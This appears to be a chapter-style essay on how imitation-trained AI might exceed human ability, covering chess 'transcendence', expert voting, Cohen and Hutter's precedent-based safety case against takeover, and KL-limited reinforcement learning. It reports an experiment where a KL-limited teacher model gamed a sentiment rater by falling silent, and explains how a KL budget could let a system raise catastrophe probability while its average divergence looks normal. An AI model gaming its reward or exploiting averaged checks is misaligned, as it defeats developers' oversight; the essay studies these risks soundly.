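Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when the classic limit holds. (This is a different team from the one that built Allie.) Suppose k experts answer the same questions, and each answer in the training data is equally likely to come from any of them. Write fᵢ(y | x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. With unlimited data, the model that predicts the answers best is the average of the experts:

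f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores. If three experts get 50%, 60% and 70% of the questions right, the model gets 60%. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so under these assumptions an exact imitator of a group can't beat the group's best member.

The model can do better if it stops choosing answers in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this. A temperature of τ usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, 35% choose a second move and 25% a third. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the three moves in these proportions. At 0.1 it plays the best move 79% of the time, and near 0 it practically always does, so a low temperature works like a vote among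 the players.

The researchers call it transcendence when a model trained only to imitate experts scores higher than the best of them. They prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature achieves this exactly when the experts' most popular answers score higher than the best expert does. This can happen even with only one expert. If she usually gives the right answer but sometimes picks one at random, the right answer is still her most frequent one, and the model will settle on it. The clerk who added every column five times relied on the same effect, but it can't correct Smith's error, because Smith forgets to carry every time.

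The researchers tested this with chess models called ChessFormer (unrelated to the Chessformer architecture behind Maia-3). Each model had 50 million weights and was trained to continue the written records of human games. The games came from about a billion played on Lichess in the first ten months of 2023, and each model was trained only on games by players up to a maximum rating. The models were given no board and no rules. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

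At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one terrible move, and the vote avoids most of these moves if different players make different ones.

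Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because the players in its training data were too similar. They propose that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. Players in the higher-capped datasets did choose less varied moves, at least in the positions common enough to measure, which were mostly openings and endgames. The explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

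A rating of 1500 is also far below that of a good club player, so the models surpassed the people they learned from while staying well within the human range. The researchers say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

Carlson's 2026 tests suggest that, at the top of that range, an imitator could play worse than the best players it imitates. A program that always played Maia-3's first choice would be a low-temperature imitator of strong players. About 5% of its moves would be serious mistakes, or about two in a 40-move game, and the best humans avoid some of these.

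### Three experts and two answers

A small example makes the limits of voting easier to see. Suppose a question has two possible answers and three experts vote on it. Each has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three experts vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. With 101 experts, the first figure rises to about 98% and the second falls to about 2%. If no expert is ever right, the majority is never right, however many vote.

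The experts' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If all three learned from the same textbook and know the same 60% of the answers, their majority vote is right 60% of the time, no more often than each expert alone.

Questions with many possible answers are easier for a crowd because the wrong votes scatter. Suppose that each of 100 experts has only a 20% chance of being right and that their wrong answers spread evenly over 40 alternatives. The right answer gets about 20 votes and each wrong one about two. So the crowd can be right even when most experts are wrong, as long as they don't make the same mistake. But if only one expert in a hundred understands the problem and answers correctly, her answer will probably lose the vote, just as a random error would.

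Pooling human answers therefore removes errors, but it does not produce an answer that no human gives. It can also lose the answer that only the most capable human gives.

### Combining what different people know

Zhang and colleagues assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, since lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of the questions in their own field correctly and 10% of those in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On an even mix of questions from the two fields, each expert alone gets 50% right. A model that copies the text exactly, with no voting, gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

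The classic limit therefore has an exception when people mostly write about what they know, because an exact imitator of a group can then beat every member of it. In this example, the imitator still does worse than someone would by always asking the right specialist, which would get 90%.

Abreu and colleagues tested such effects with simulated experts and made-up facts. They replaced the names in a real database of facts with fictional ones, so that the language models they trained couldn't already know the answers. Each expert wrote paragraphs that mixed correct and incorrect facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their paragraphs got over 80% right. In another experiment, where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model learned nearly all of them if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they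 knew.

The most relevant experiment tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which town a composer was born in, while another knows which river runs through the town, so neither can say which river runs through the composer's birthplace. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on the individual facts, along with 80,000 examples in which one expert knew both halves. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that required two experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. When the model first wrote down the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, it got over 60% right.

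To answer these questions, the model had to combine two things that different people knew. A vote would not have helped, since no single expert could have given the correct answer, but two experts could have worked it out by talking to each other.

Even so, combining human knowledge could take a system a long way. If human knowledge has 5,000 fields, they form about 12.5 million pairs, and most of the relevant specialists will never meet. A model that combined their knowledge well might find a treatment that follows from one result in chemistry and another in medicine. Finding an idea that no combination of existing knowledge contains would be harder. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill discovery" and say their framework doesn't cover it.

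### What the lack of a precedent rules out

Cohen and Hutter base their safety case on two premises, that no human has gained total control over humanity and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an imitator toward being hard to tell apart from a person, so they think anyone who predicts such a disaster from an imitator needs a very rigorous argument.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments of this kind. According to one, an imitator might come to treat its output as part of a story about a superintelligent AI, and then carry out the ending in which the AI takes over the world. They answer that a human author can describe a takeover only in outline, because people can't produce a plan that would work, so an imitator of the author won't produce one either. Another argument is that "achieve the goal in the best possible way" may be a simpler explanation of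 human behavior than "achieve it as a human would", so the system might learn the first. They answer that even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from perfect planning, and that an advanced imitator would notice the difference.

Both answers also apply to useful work. A novelist can write about a scientist who cures a disease that nobody can cure, but the novel won't contain working instructions for the cure. An imitator that printed such instructions would be as easy to tell apart from the novelist as one that printed a working plan for a takeover. The same is true of the two factors of the 100-digit number, and of AlphaGo's Move 37, which Leike and colleagues describe as a move that no human would have recommended. An argument from precedent rules out whatever people have been unable to do, whether or not they would have wanted to do it.

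This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, since they claim only that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. But it is a problem for anyone who wants both that assurance and superhuman results from the same system. A defender could drop the premise about precedent and keep the one about extinction, which concerns what people want and so rules out extinction but not cures. The safety case would then rest entirely on motives that nobody has tested at that level of power.

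The lack of a precedent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people regularly do things for the first time. Before 1969 nobody had walked on the Moon, but a perfect imitation of everyone involved in the Apollo program would have put someone there. The system's limits depend on what people would be likely to do with the same time and resources.

Suppose a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of making a certain discovery in a year of work. A perfect copy of her would have the same chance. But 10,000 such copies running at 100 times human speed would do a million years of work in a year. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one made the discovery would be about 63%. The discovery could be a cure or a weapon. Speed and numbers therefore make imitation more capable, but they also weaken the assurance that something won't happen because no human has done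 it.

### Seeking a reward while staying close to people

Developers can also train a system to pursue a reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a model of human behavior. *RL with KL penalties* treats the result as a reweighting of that model. In the paper's full title, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), "RL" stands for reinforcement learning. If π₀(x) is the probability that the human model gives to output x, and r(x) is the reward for x, the best policy is

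π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the human model gives a valid proof a probability of one in a million. If the proof earns a reward of 20 and everything else earns 0, the new policy produces it 99.8% of the time. If the human model gives the proof a probability of zero, no reward can make the system produce it.

This design is therefore limited to actions to which the human model gives some probability, but these may achieve far more than people normally do. Making a one-in-a-million action nearly certain requires a KL divergence of about 14 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). Running the human model millions of times and keeping the best result has a similar effect, as with the proofs that developers found among ten billion attempts.

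A KL limit treats dangerous actions the same way, and it rules one out completely only if the action's original probability is exactly zero. With a total budget of 10 nats, a system could raise the probability of a catastrophe from e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁴³, to about 10%. The divergence is an average, so the system can stay within its budget by behaving normally the other 90% of the time.

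Cohen and colleagues proved, using grue-like twins, that a learned human model only weakly limits a system after a simple unprecedented event, however trustworthy the people the model learned from. Most of the divergence from the model comes from the switch to the new behavior, and continuing that behavior adds almost none.

One experiment tested for a similar effect in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model, wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a system based on Mixtral learned to write the teacher's side. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as more positive. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher could diverge from ordinary Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats.

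The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both had gone silent, staying silent required little further divergence from the human model. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats allows a system to do reliably what the human model does about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." The system stayed close to the model of human text but was probably much further from the behavior of the people who wrote it.

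Another language model, comparing transcripts, chose ordinary Mixtral over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had a lower average divergence per token, but silence was no less frequent. Developers who check only that average could miss the change. The experiment used a few training runs and a model that is now old, and it did not test the theorem's claim that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple. But it does show a system finding an inhuman, low-divergence pattern within a KL limit.

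Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator from their earlier work as the limit instead. If three plausible models of a person give some action probabilities of 3%, 0.2% and 0, the cautious imitator uses the lowest, 0, so no finite divergence budget allows the action. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a system that stays within a given divergence of the cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the person.

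The researchers summarize this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The system would sometimes have to stop and ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently enough to test the idea. The researchers expect such a system to reach "decently-superhuman performance" at best. It could reliably do things that people do only rarely, but nothing that people would never do.

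### Comparing the ceilings

The designs differ in how they could exceed human ability and in what would still hold them back.

| Design | How it could exceed people | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | Covers many specialists' fields | The ability of the people it copies |
| Pooled imitation | Removes scattered errors and combines knowledge | Shared errors, and ideas that nobody has had |
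| Faster or more numerous imitators | More working time and more attempts | Problems on which more human work makes no progress |
| Amplified humans | Many helpers share a large problem | Problems that people can't divide into manageable parts |
| Cognitive emulation | Human reasoning steps without slips or delays | Steps that people can follow, and the intended human range |
| KL-limited reinforcement learning | Makes rare human actions common | The budget, and whatever the human model rules out |

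How much these differences matter depends on the problem. Reading ten billion words of hospital records and tallying what they contain would take one person about 333 years. The 10,000 fast copies could do it in about three hours, using skills they already have. Testing possible factors of the 100-digit number one at a time would still be hopeless. If each test takes a person one second, the copies would get through about 32 trillion in a year, and a 50-digit factor could be any of some 10⁴⁹ numbers. But people have published much better methods, so a copy that could write and run a program would finish within hours. Its limit would then be what people with computers can do, which is already far more than an unaided person can.

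More copies of a human imitator help with an unsolved conjecture only if a person with enough time would have some chance of finding the proof. The copies would also have to keep learning as they worked, which imitators with fixed weights may be unable to do.

Developers can do more with a system that imitates a person's reasoning than with one that imitates her answers. Leike and colleagues give the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert would ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. If six million people eat one each per year and a pineapple stays in storage for two weeks, there are about 230,000. A system that learns to divide questions this way can answer many that no expert has considered, and developers can have it answer the parts in parallel.

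They could also train a second model to predict the final answers directly, or look for contradictions in the expert's reasoning and resolve them. Either step could make the system more capable, but neither is simply imitation. The second model might reach its answers differently from the expert, and if two of the expert's judgments conflict, somebody has to decide which to keep.

The higher ceilings also depend on a good way to choose among results. Pooled imitation only counts what people said, so it needs no outside evaluator, but it stays close to what people already know. A system with billions of attempts or a strong reward can go much further, and the evaluator then determines what it finds. A proof checker is a good evaluator because it rejects false proofs, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly. The sentiment rater in the teaching experiment was a bad one, and the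 system trained with it stopped talking to the student.
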